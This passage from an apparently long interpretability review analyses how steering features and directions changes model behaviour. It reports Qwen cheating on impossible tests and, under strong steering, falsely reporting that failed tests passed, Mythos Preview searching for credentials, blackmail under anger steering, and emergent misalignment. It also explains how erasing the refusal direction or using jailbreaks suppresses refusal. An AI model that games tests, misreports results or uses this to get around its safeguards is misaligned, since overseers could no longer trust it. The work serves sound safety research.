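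If the emotion vectors showed little activity during the cover-up while features for concealment and manipulation were strongly active, the emotion vectors would capture little of how the model represented what it was doing. Peiris also suggests calculating how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors, and checking whether features for cheating become active before or after the "desperate" vector does.

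If emotion vectors showed little activation during concealment, that would show that monitoring emotions can miss it. It would not show that "peaceful" is merely a proxy in the destructive-action experiments, since a model's functional emotions could affect some behaviours and not others. Strong activation would be even less decisive, because the situational hypothesis is also consistent with emotion vectors being active whenever a situation has emotional content.

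Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "emotion" for a different reason. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, but Goldenberg and Gross see no sign that Claude's vectors reorganise its processing in this way. They prefer to call the vectors semantic representations of emotional concepts. Their argument is about what counts as an emotion, whereas Peiris predicts that monitoring would fail in particular cases.

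The situational idea can be tested by building a vector for a situation and comparing it with an emotion vector. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, did this for tasks going badly. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or cheating, and took the difference between the average activations. They then steered Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model, on a coding task whose contradictory tests made an honest solution impossible. The table shows the cheating rate as they subtracted more of the "going badly" direction. For runs without cheating, the last column shows the share of replies to a failed test that pointed out the contradiction.

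| Steering strength | Cheating | Points out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | not given |
| −0.125 | 83% | not given |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At −0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. At −0.5, it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even straight after a message that they had failed. The strongest steering was the most successful only if judged by the cheating rate alone. As with anger and blackmail, the unwanted behaviour disappeared because the model failed in a different way.

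On a different task, the unsteered model cheated 41% of the time. Adding the direction raised this rate to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25. The effect did not reverse within the range of strengths where the model's output stayed coherent.

At −0.25, subtracting "going badly" reduced cheating more than subtracting a desperation vector did, as we would expect from Peiris's hypothesis. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the direction into parts, the mood-related part had the strongest effect on its own. Situation and emotion may be too entangled in the model for either hypothesis to be entirely right.

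Their measurements also help show how steering compares with natural activity, which the credential search left open. Over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, activity along the "going badly" direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual stream's length. That increase is about a tenth of the push at a steering strength of 0.25. The rise tended to precede cheating, but most runs without cheating reached the same level at some point. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, the direction distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure.

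### Valence and arousal in smaller models

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to these scales in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled text, had each model rate the emotions for valence and arousal, and fitted two perpendicular axes that best predicted the ratings.

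Steering along the arousal axis changed behaviour almost steadily in one direction. Llama refused 86.5% of harmful requests without steering, 93.5% at a strength of −0.3 (towards low arousal) and 59.5% at +0.3. Higher arousal also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with an opinion the user had stated. On political questions, it agreed 61% of the time at −0.3, 78% without steering and 84% at +0.3. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate also fell, from 95.5% at low arousal to 67% at high arousal, but this required strengths about seven times as large as Llama's.

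The largest effects call for more caution. Arousal steering at +0.45 cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests to 5%, but steering this strong in either direction produced abnormal text in 29% to 71% of outputs. Lowering arousal, with steering at −0.45, made Llama refuse safe requests too, and its refusals on one set of them rose from 8% to 86%.

Steering along valence had a less orderly effect. On one set of opinion questions, Llama agreed with the user 97% of the time without steering, 85% when steered towards pleasant emotions and 91% when steered towards unpleasant ones. Agreement fell in both directions, like the credential search, but a starting rate of 97% left hardly any room for an increase.

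The two axes don't fully explain the effects of single emotions. Adding the vector for joy raised Llama's refusals of harmful requests to 95.5%, and adding those for excitement, anger and sadness also raised refusals. Joy and excitement are pleasant and intense, yet steering towards intensity along the arousal axis reduced refusals. A likely reason is that Sun and colleagues computed each emotion's vector by comparison with neutral text, so all the vectors would share a component for emotional text in general. The researchers averaged this component out before fitting the axes. Anthropic's emotion vectors lack it because Anthropic subtracted the average across emotions.

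Low arousal isn't always protective either. It made Llama refuse more, and "calm" reduced blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, but "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more destructive. The way Llama refuses may partly explain the difference. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77% of its refusals and in none of its compliant answers. When Sun and colleagues stopped the model from updating its scores for 21 such telltale tokens as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering. They concluded that arousal steering works largely by making these words more or less likely. Changing the odds of "I can't" may have little effect on whether an agent runs a command that overwrites a colleague's branch or pauses to think.

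## Features that mostly promote what they are named after

Researchers have amplified other features linked to harmful behaviour and got more of that behaviour, even under strong steering, so the dual role is not a general rule. The most informative cases come from Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Comparing them with the credential search suggests some reasons why some features might inhibit misbehaviour when others don't.

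### Unsafe code and scams in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on security vulnerabilities in code. They clamped it to five times its maximum observed activation while the model wrote a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!". C marks the end of a text with an extra byte, so copying these 13 characters takes 14 bytes of memory. The unsteered model reserved 14 bytes and released them afterwards. The steered model never released the memory and reserved only 13 bytes, so the copy would run one byte past the end. This is a buffer overflow, a common kind of security vulnerability.

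Other features had similarly direct effects. Amplifying a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, made the model write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. When asked for an email requesting money, the unsteered model declined and called the request unethical. With a feature for scam emails amplified to ten times its maximum, it wrote an urgent appeal for a transfer of $1,000,000. By contrast, strong steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature made Mythos Preview refuse more often.

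Claude 3 Sonnet also had a feature for harmful content that seemed to contribute to refusals. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, the model's answer began "I cannot". Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each feature had contributed to the word "cannot", and the top one fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. They don't report steering with it, so we don't know whether amplifying it would have produced more refusals. But two features that fire on descriptions of crime apparently had opposite relationships to refusal in the same model.

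### Hateful text and self-condemnation

The closest thing to a dual role in Claude 3 Sonnet involved a feature related to hatred and slurs. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 20 times its maximum activation, twice the top of their usual range. The model alternated between writing racist screeds and attacking itself for them, calling its output "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot". The researchers found this unnerving, partly because it suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

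This looks like an early sign of what Anthropic proposed two years later, that a single feature can represent both transgressive content and disapproval of it. If so, the disapproval wasn't enough to stop the hateful text, because Claude 3 Sonnet kept returning to it even at a very high amplification strength.

The self-condemnation has at least two other possible explanations. A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and Anthropic had trained this model to avoid hateful text, so other features could have produced the disapproval in response to what it had just written. The self-condemnation could also have been more hatred, now directed at the model itself, since it wrote that it "should be eliminated from the internet". Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the unsteered model the same screed as if it had written it. If the model condemned itself just as harshly,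 the feature would not be needed to explain the disapproval.

A milder example, a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias in professions, suggests how behaviour and criticism might end up in the same feature. Templeton and colleagues prompted the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it generated some completions with "she" and some with "he". With the feature at five times its maximum, it generated a statement that people typically complete the sentence with a feminine pronoun, an example, and a comment on how stereotypes influence the way we think. Text that discusses a stereotype usually states it as well, so a feature learned from such text may promote both the stereotype and discussion of it.

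Each of these results is an individual output at one reported strength. They show that strong amplification can produce the behaviour in a feature's label, but not how often it does so or how the effect changes with strength. The unsafe-code feature, for example, might have produced refusals at another strength.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of GPT-4o, measured behaviour over a range of amplification strengths. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment in the same model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with bad advice. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it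 suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They then narrowed down the features in four steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 features that had increased across nine misaligned models.
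2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a strength of 0.4, on much the same scale as Anthropic's.
3. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of responses were incoherent.
4. They selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

A GPT-4o grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and the researchers counted answers rated 4 or 5 as misaligned. The grader had separate labels for refusals, incoherent text and absurd or satirical answers.

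The strongest of the ten features fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. For example, when a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, with strengths from −0.05 to −0.75 and the same limit on incoherence. Positive and negative steering therefore had opposite effects, whereas in Mythos Preview both reduced the credential search.

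In the domains that Wang and colleagues examined, the average increase in the feature's natural activity after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona also made it better at predicting the incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost all the correct advice. This would explain why training on bad advice strengthens the feature. The model already has a character who would give such advice, and making that character more active is an easy way to fit the new examples. Doing so also strengthens the character's other habits, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond cars.

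However, the search was likely to miss dual-role features. A feature that raised misalignment at a strength of 0.1 but caused refusals at 0.4 would have failed the test at 0.4, and the researchers would have dropped it. We therefore can't infer from the ten features they kept how common the dual role is in GPT-4o.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. One fires on satirical bad advice, such as a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace, and another on sarcastic accounts of what not to do. People who write such texts disapprove of what they recommend, yet amplifying the features made GPT-4o more misaligned. Evidently, a feature doesn't inhibit misbehaviour just because the text that activates it has a negative connotation. One possible reason is that satirists express disapproval by giving the bad advice, so a model that continues in the same voice gives it too.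 In a security warning, by contrast, the writer tells the reader outright not to do something.

### Open-weight models

The finding has since held up in models whose weights are public. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four such models before and after fine-tuning on misaligned data. Features for jailbreak personas (characters users ask a model to play so that it drops its safeguards), sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active. Steering with single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62%, and lowered the rates in misaligned models almost to their original levels.

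The 62% is the highest rate they obtained, so it doesn't describe a typical feature. If refusals count towards the total number of answers, at most 38% of the answers in the 62% case were refusals.

Fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so the misaligned models may have lost some of their usual character as well as gained a worse one. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for likely origins of the features that controlled misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

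### Why the results might differ

The table compares the main cases. Its third column gives a tentative reading of whether each feature represents something a model might do or a character who might do it.

| Model and feature | Task | Act or character | Reported strengths | Refusals scored separately | Effect of strong amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, "unsafe and risky code" | Agent's actions | Act | Range of negative and positive fractions of residual-stream length | Yes, plotted | Less credential searching, more refusals |
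| Claude 3 Sonnet, unsafe code | Writing code | Act | 5 times maximum activation | No | Insecure code |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, hatred and slurs | Writing text | Act | 20 times maximum activation | No | Hateful text and self-condemnation |
| GPT-4o, toxic persona | Chat answers | Character | 0.05 to 0.75 in both directions, with at most 10% incoherence | Separate label, but the main score counts only misaligned answers | More misaligned answers |

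The range of strengths tested probably doesn't explain the toxic persona result. Anthropic found that suppression often began well before the output became incoherent, and Wang and colleagues steered up to the point where incoherence reached 10%. If the toxic persona had behaved like the features in Mythos Preview, misalignment should have fallen again within that range. For Claude 3 Sonnet, only one strength was reported per feature, so the limited range could easily explain the results.

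The task may matter more. In a chat answer, the misbehaviour is complete once the model writes the answer, whereas an agent takes many steps and can detect a risk at any of them. The starting rates also differed. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without steering, so amplification could hardly lower the rate, but the credential search probably started from a high one. Wang and colleagues steered their misaligned models only away from the toxic persona. Steering those models towards it would be a better test, because their misalignment could either rise or fall.

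The other possibility is that features for acts and features for characters work differently. Suppose a model's behaviour depends partly on its representation of who is speaking, normally a helpful and cautious assistant. Amplifying a feature for an act, such as reading another program's memory, would make the model represent that act without changing the speaker, so the assistant could still refuse. Amplifying a feature for a villain would replace the assistant with a character who has no objection, so the misbehaviour would continue until the text became incoherent.

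Some evidence suggests that steering can change who is speaking. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent the assistant in a dialogue, and clamped it to minus two times its maximum activation. Claude 3 Sonnet then said it was a person when asked who it was. The hateful-text result also fits this idea, if the assistant was still present and condemned what the steering had made it write.

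But several features for acts, such as the unsafe-code and scam-email features in Claude 3 Sonnet, promoted misbehaviour without any reported objection. Of the features Wang and colleagues steered in GPT-4o, one for "description of crimes" most increased sabotage in scenarios where a model could remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. These scenarios resemble an agent's work more than the 44 chat questions do, so the result is also evidence that the type of task doesn't explain everything. The toxic persona did not increase every kind of misbehaviour, since it did not make GPT-4o more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

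Researchers need to classify each feature as representing a character or an act before they steer with it. Otherwise, a defender of the hypothesis could reply that the scam-email feature represents a scammer, and the hypothesis would be impossible to refute. Wang and colleagues provide one way to classify features. They compared jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a transgressive character with jailbreaks that use other tricks. In about 93% of pairs with one prompt of each kind, the toxic persona feature was more active on the prompt that asked for a character. A feature for an act should be about equally active on both kinds.

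A supposed character feature might also capture only a writing style, such as crude or theatrical language. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a test for separating persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled. It also identifies persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares them with random directions as a control. This control matters because a large push in an arbitrary direction could weaken a model's usual behaviour even if that direction represents no character.

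Existing results can't separate the hypothesis from the other explanations, because the models, tasks and training all changed along with the type of feature. A better test would steer one model with an act feature and, separately, a character feature, on both chat questions and agent tasks, and plot refusals at every strength. If only the act feature led to refusals on both kinds of task, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If both features led to refusals on agent tasks but neither did on chat questions, the task would be the better explanation.

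## The refusal-circuit explanation: recognising harm and declining to act

Anthropic's explanation of the dual role is a chain of four claims:

1. A feature such as "unsafe and risky code" represents both the content of an act and a negative connotation.
2. Weak steering makes the act more salient.
3. Strong steering engages a refusal pathway through the connotation.
4. Refusal eventually overrides the act.

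Anthropic did not test these claims individually, but other researchers have studied several of them in other models, mostly by examining how a chat assistant comes to refuse a harmful request.

### How salience and refusal could combine

Suppose that a model carries out an act whenever it considers the act and does not refuse. The rate of the act at steering strength *s* is then

$$P(\text{act}) = c(s)\,\bigl(1 - r(s)\bigr)$$

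Here *c* is the probability that the model considers the act, and *r* is the probability that it refuses after considering it. In the invented numbers below, both probabilities rise with steering strength, while the rate of the act rises and then falls.

| Steering strength | Considers the act | Refuses after considering it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 8% | 55% |
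| 0.1 | 75% | 47% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 94% | 5% |

The rise depends on refusal starting slowly. If the model had refused 40% of the time at a strength of 0.05, instead of 8%, the rate of the act would have dropped to 36% straight away. In general, a slightly stronger push raises the rate only if

$$\frac{c'(s)}{c(s)} > \frac{r'(s)}{1 - r(s)}$$

The left side is the proportional growth in considering the act, and the right side is the proportional loss to refusal. A feature with two opposing effects therefore produces a rise and fall only if salience grows faster at first and refusal overtakes it later. If *c* starts close to 100%, as it may have in the credential search, there is little room for a rise.

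Anthropic doesn't explain why refusal should start only at strong amplification. One possibility is that the refusal pathway has a threshold and responds only once the signs of harm are strong enough.

### The refusal direction

Research on how models refuse grew quickly after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average residual stream activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones to get a direction. Erasing this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one steered model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

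Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds that 11 categories of refusal each have their own direction but share a core of SAE features. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that none of the SAE features that best match the refusal direction in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models worked as a switch on its own.

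If a "guilt/refusal circuit" exists in Mythos Preview, it is probably a group of features. This is compatible with Anthropic's explanation, which requires only a route from the "unsafe and risky code" feature into that group. But the existence of a refusal direction doesn't show that such a route exists, or even that the direction represents danger. When the steered model declined to discuss yoga, it may have represented yoga as dangerous, or the steering may have pushed it to decline and it then wrote a matching reason.

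### Judging harm and declining

Anthropic's explanation is that the model refuses after representing something as bad, so it depends on the difference between recognising harm and declining to act. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate the two in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting markers between the instruction and the model's reply. Without these markers, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9%.

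The researchers then looked at cases where the model decided wrongly. When it accepted a harmful instruction, its activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmful instructions, but by the last marker they resembled those for instructions it had accepted. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Judgements of harm thus seem to appear mainly at the end of the instruction, and the decision to refuse at the end of the markers.

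Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction from each place. The harmfulness direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the average difference between refused and accepted instructions at the last marker. When each was added at its best layer, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

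The researchers added a question to each instruction to test whether the directions changed the model's judgement of harm or only its reply. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because a stronger judgement of harm should now lead to the affirmative answer.

| Steering Qwen2 on a harmless instruction | Answer to "could this cause harm?" |
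|---|---|
| None | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Generally stays "No" |
| Subtract the refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" |

The bottom row is the most informative about the refusal direction. If subtracting this direction made an instruction seem less harmful, the model should have kept answering "No". It moved towards "Certainly" instead, so the direction seems to control whether the reply sounds like a refusal or an acceptance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model declining factual questions. The refusal direction split into features for polite, hedging and apologetic language, and only the feature that writes the opening token had the causal effect.

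If Anthropic's explanation is right, the "unsafe and risky code" feature should act like the harmfulness direction. Consistent with this, Mythos Preview often flagged the task as unsafe when strongly steered. But the yoga example shows that a model may cite danger even when researchers steer it with a refusal direction. A question like the one Zhao and colleagues used would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask the steered model to answer yes if reading another program's memory might cause harm, and see whether steering changes the answer.

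The separation between judging harm and refusing also makes the original credential search less puzzling. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their internal measure of harmfulness barely changed. Some jailbreaks also suppressed the signs of refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Mythos Preview may similarly have represented its search as risky without refusing to carry it out.

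### From particular harms to refusal

If models represent harm and refusal separately, Anthropic's explanation depends on recognition of harm causing refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For each of seven categories of harmful request, Yeo and colleagues found a small set of SAE features that affected refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories, and the researchers treated these as refusal features. They treated the remaining features, which varied with the category, as harm features for topics such as violence or drugs.

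They then multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt, where those are most active. They also measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot". As a control, they did the same to 100 times as many random features.

| Model | Features changed | Fall in refusal-feature activity | Drop in probability of "I" |
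|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

Harm features therefore influence refusal features. Another experiment by Yeo and colleagues suggests that, in Llama, harm features affect behaviour mostly through refusal features. When the researchers suppressed only the harm features and held the refusal features at their original values, Llama mostly kept refusing. Gemma was more affected, so its harm features may also influence the reply in other ways.

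Like Zhao and colleagues, they found that jailbreaks affect refusal more than the recognition of harm, at least in Llama. They compared successful jailbreaks with plainly worded versions of the same requests. In Llama, refusal features were 40% less active on the jailbreaks, and harm features only 10% less active. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% less active and harm features 49% less active.

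This supports a causal link from harm to refusal, but the experiments differ from Anthropic's in two ways. Yeo and colleagues searched only among features whose directions were close to the refusal direction, so their harm features are not a fair sample of all features about harm. A feature like "unsafe and risky code" might never have qualified. They also turned down a group of harm features to see whether refusal weakened, whereas the dual role involves amplifying a single feature. Refusal may require an active harm feature even if amplifying that feature doesn't always trigger refusal.

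### A traced path in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a refusal through more of its steps in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses a replacement model that approximates part of Haiku's computation with 30 million features. Attribution graphs drawn from this replacement model estimate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token.

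Haiku declines when a user asks how to make a bomb. The graph for the first word of its reply shows roughly this sequence:

1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons.
2. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb.
3. Those features activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, these activate features for harmful requests and refusals.
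5. The harmful-request and refusal features promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same general structure in the connections between features across many prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into features for harmful requests in general. These specific features fire mostly on the kind of text that models read in pretraining, while the harmful-request features typically fire in conversations with an assistant. When the researchers trained sets of features on pretraining text alone, they found very few for refusal. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to refusal.

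"Unsafe and risky code" looks like one of those particular dangers, so a similar connection in Mythos Preview would not be surprising. But even with such a connection, amplifying the feature might not produce a refusal. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote a backdoor. The connection may have been weaker in that model, or the harmful-request features may also have required a harmful request from the user, which steering did not supply.

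The most relevant test in the Haiku study uses a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asks Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote "BOMB", gave a sentence of instructions, and then declined to continue. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the token "BOMB", at ten times the activation it later reached in the reply, the harmful-request features also became active. This is close to what Anthropic proposes for strong steering, since amplifying a feature for a harmful act activated features on the path to refusal.

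The unsteered reply may also hint at a threshold. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active on "BOMB", but only at about 30% and 10% of the peak levels they reached when the user asked directly, and Haiku went on with the instructions. Lindsey and colleagues instead suggest that the delay occurred because Haiku had not yet connected the word "bomb" with the request to make one. They report only one amplification strength for this test, so it doesn't show whether weaker amplification would have made Haiku more willing to continue.

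Haiku also shows how refusal can compete with another response. When it is asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, some features promote naming a sport and others promote saying it can't answer. The second group has the stronger effect, and Haiku apologises. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" group. The researchers activated the "unknown name" features on that question, but this was apparently not enough to make Haiku decline. These refusals are a response to missing information rather than harm, but they show that amplifying a feature upstream of refusal doesn't always produce a refusal.

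Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The replacement model also does not explain Haiku's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The traced path is strong evidence that some refusals use this kind of mechanism, but much weaker evidence about refusals in general.

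### Harmful requests and harmful actions

Most of this research concerns harmful requests, but the user in the credential search asked only for a bug fix and a signed commit. The harm came from Mythos Preview's own actions. A pathway that recognises harmful requests might not respond to commands the model itself issues.

The acronym jailbreak suggests that a model's own words can trigger a refusal. By the time Haiku declined, features for making a bomb were active on the words "To make a bomb" in its reply, and they promoted features for harmful requests. But the user had also asked for something harmful, so we can't tell whether the model's own words would have been enough.

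It is also unclear what Mythos Preview was refusing, because the steering applied to the user's request as well as the model's own commands. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless instructions by adding the harmfulness direction to the instructions' tokens. Strong steering may likewise have made Mythos Preview treat the whole task as dangerous, without making it better at recognising what was wrong with searching for credentials.

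Anthropic describes the model flagging "the task" as unsafe, but the model could have been reacting to either the request or its own plan. Steering only while the model writes its own commands would help distinguish the two. If the refusals disappeared, that would suggest the model had been reacting to the request, whereas if they remained, it was more likely reacting to its own plan.

### The nearest emotion vectors

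Anthropic's most direct evidence that the "unsafe and risky code" feature has a negative connotation comes from comparing the feature's direction with emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors were all for unpleasant, intense emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

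A value of 0.13 can look large or small depending on the comparison. For two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions, the cosine is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

If we assume the residual stream of Mythos Preview has 10,000 dimensions, this gives 0.01. The observed similarity would be 13 times as large, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

However, the feature's cosine similarity with the "hateful" vector is 0.13, so only about 1.7% (0.13²) of its squared length lies along that vector. Steering with the feature at a strength of 0.2 would add a push of only 0.026 along the "hateful" vector. A push of 0.1 would require a strength of about 0.77.

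Random directions are also a poor comparison because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so vectors computed from them can overlap even when they represent unrelated things. If, for illustration, the vectors effectively varied in only 400 dimensions, a typical chance similarity would be 0.05. If Anthropic compared the feature with 171 emotion vectors, as in its study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these behaved like independent random directions, the closest would have a similarity of about 0.13 by chance.

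A better comparison would use other features from the same SAE, such as those for harmless code. If their closest emotions were also "hateful" and "disgusted" at around 0.13, the result would not be specific to unsafe code. The evidence for a negative connotation would be stronger if their similarities were much lower or their closest emotions were pleasant. Anthropic does not report this comparison.

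The agreement among all ten emotions is also closer to one observation than to ten independent ones, because vectors for similar emotions probably overlap. If "hateful" and "enraged" had a similarity of 0.9, a feature with a similarity of 0.13 to one would be expected to have a similarity of about 0.12 to the other. Still, the feature does lean towards unpleasant emotions, as Anthropic's explanation predicts.

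It is less clear whether this similarity reflects disapproval. Disgust could be a reaction to a dangerous act, but hatred and rage might describe the person committing it. A feature for risky code could overlap with hostility because people write malicious code to hurt someone. The overlap would then come from the act itself, and would give the model no reason to refuse. In Sonnet 4.5, moderate steering with the anger vector made blackmail more common, so similarity to "enraged" does not guarantee restraint.

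The frustration and paranoia vectors are somewhat better evidence for the refusal-circuit explanation, because they made Mythos Preview more cautious about destructive actions. But Anthropic reported more deliberation in those experiments, not more refusals, and the "unsafe and risky code" feature overlaps only slightly with the emotion vectors it most resembles.

A low similarity is also weak evidence against the explanation. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues extracted had an average cosine similarity of around 0.1. They considered this low because the activations for refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could still produce refusals. Later layers can turn activity along one direction into activity along another, even if the two are almost at right angles. A negative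 connotation could therefore lie in how later layers respond to the feature and not appear in the feature's own direction.

The word "guilt" in "guilt/refusal circuit" labels an internal direction or feature and is not evidence that the model feels guilty. Anthropic says in the same system card that it remains deeply uncertain whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. The explanation doesn't depend on the answer, because a pathway from recognising harm to refusing could work the same way with or without feelings.

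### What remains an inference for Mythos Preview

The table separates the evidence for each part of the explanation by where it comes from.

| Claim | Evidence from other models | Evidence from Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The feature represents the content of the act | Amplifying similar features in Claude 3 Sonnet produced insecure code and scam emails | The feature peaked at the most intrusive step, and steering away from it stopped the model considering /proc |
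| The feature has a negative connotation | Features for particular dangers feed into harmful-request features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Slight similarity to unpleasant emotions, with no comparison to other features |
| Weak steering promotes the act before refusal takes over | None of these refusal studies tested it | Reported without figures in unplotted settings |
| Recognising harm leads to refusal | Interventions in Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and a traced path in Haiku | Inferred from refusals under strong steering |
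| Refusal can override another response | Competing features in Haiku, for questions it can't answer | Refusals rose as the credential search fell |

The link from recognising harm to refusing is the best-supported part of this explanation, though the evidence comes from other models. A similar pathway probably exists in Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also trained to refuse harmful requests, but it is still an inference that the "unsafe and risky code" feature engages it. The least-supported part is the claim that refusal begins only when the feature is strongly amplified. Without that claim, the explanation would predict that misbehaviour falls steadily as amplification increases, instead of rising and then falling.

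## How a curve can rise and fall without a special circuit

When a model chooses among several options, strengthening a push in one direction can make an option more likely at first and then less likely, because another option gains even more from the push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a version of this for single-token probabilities. The same effect could make misbehaviour rise and then fall, and it is a simpler explanation than a refusal pathway with a threshold, which could also produce that curve.

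### Why most tokens have a peak

The proof concerns a model much simpler than a real language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from only one group. The model stores a vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

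The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that a token's probability depends only on the concept of the context, and is higher when the token belongs to the same concept. For example, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The second is that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

The steering vector is again a difference of averages. Adding it at strength α changes each token's logit by α times a fixed number *M*, so the steered probability of token *z* is

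$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

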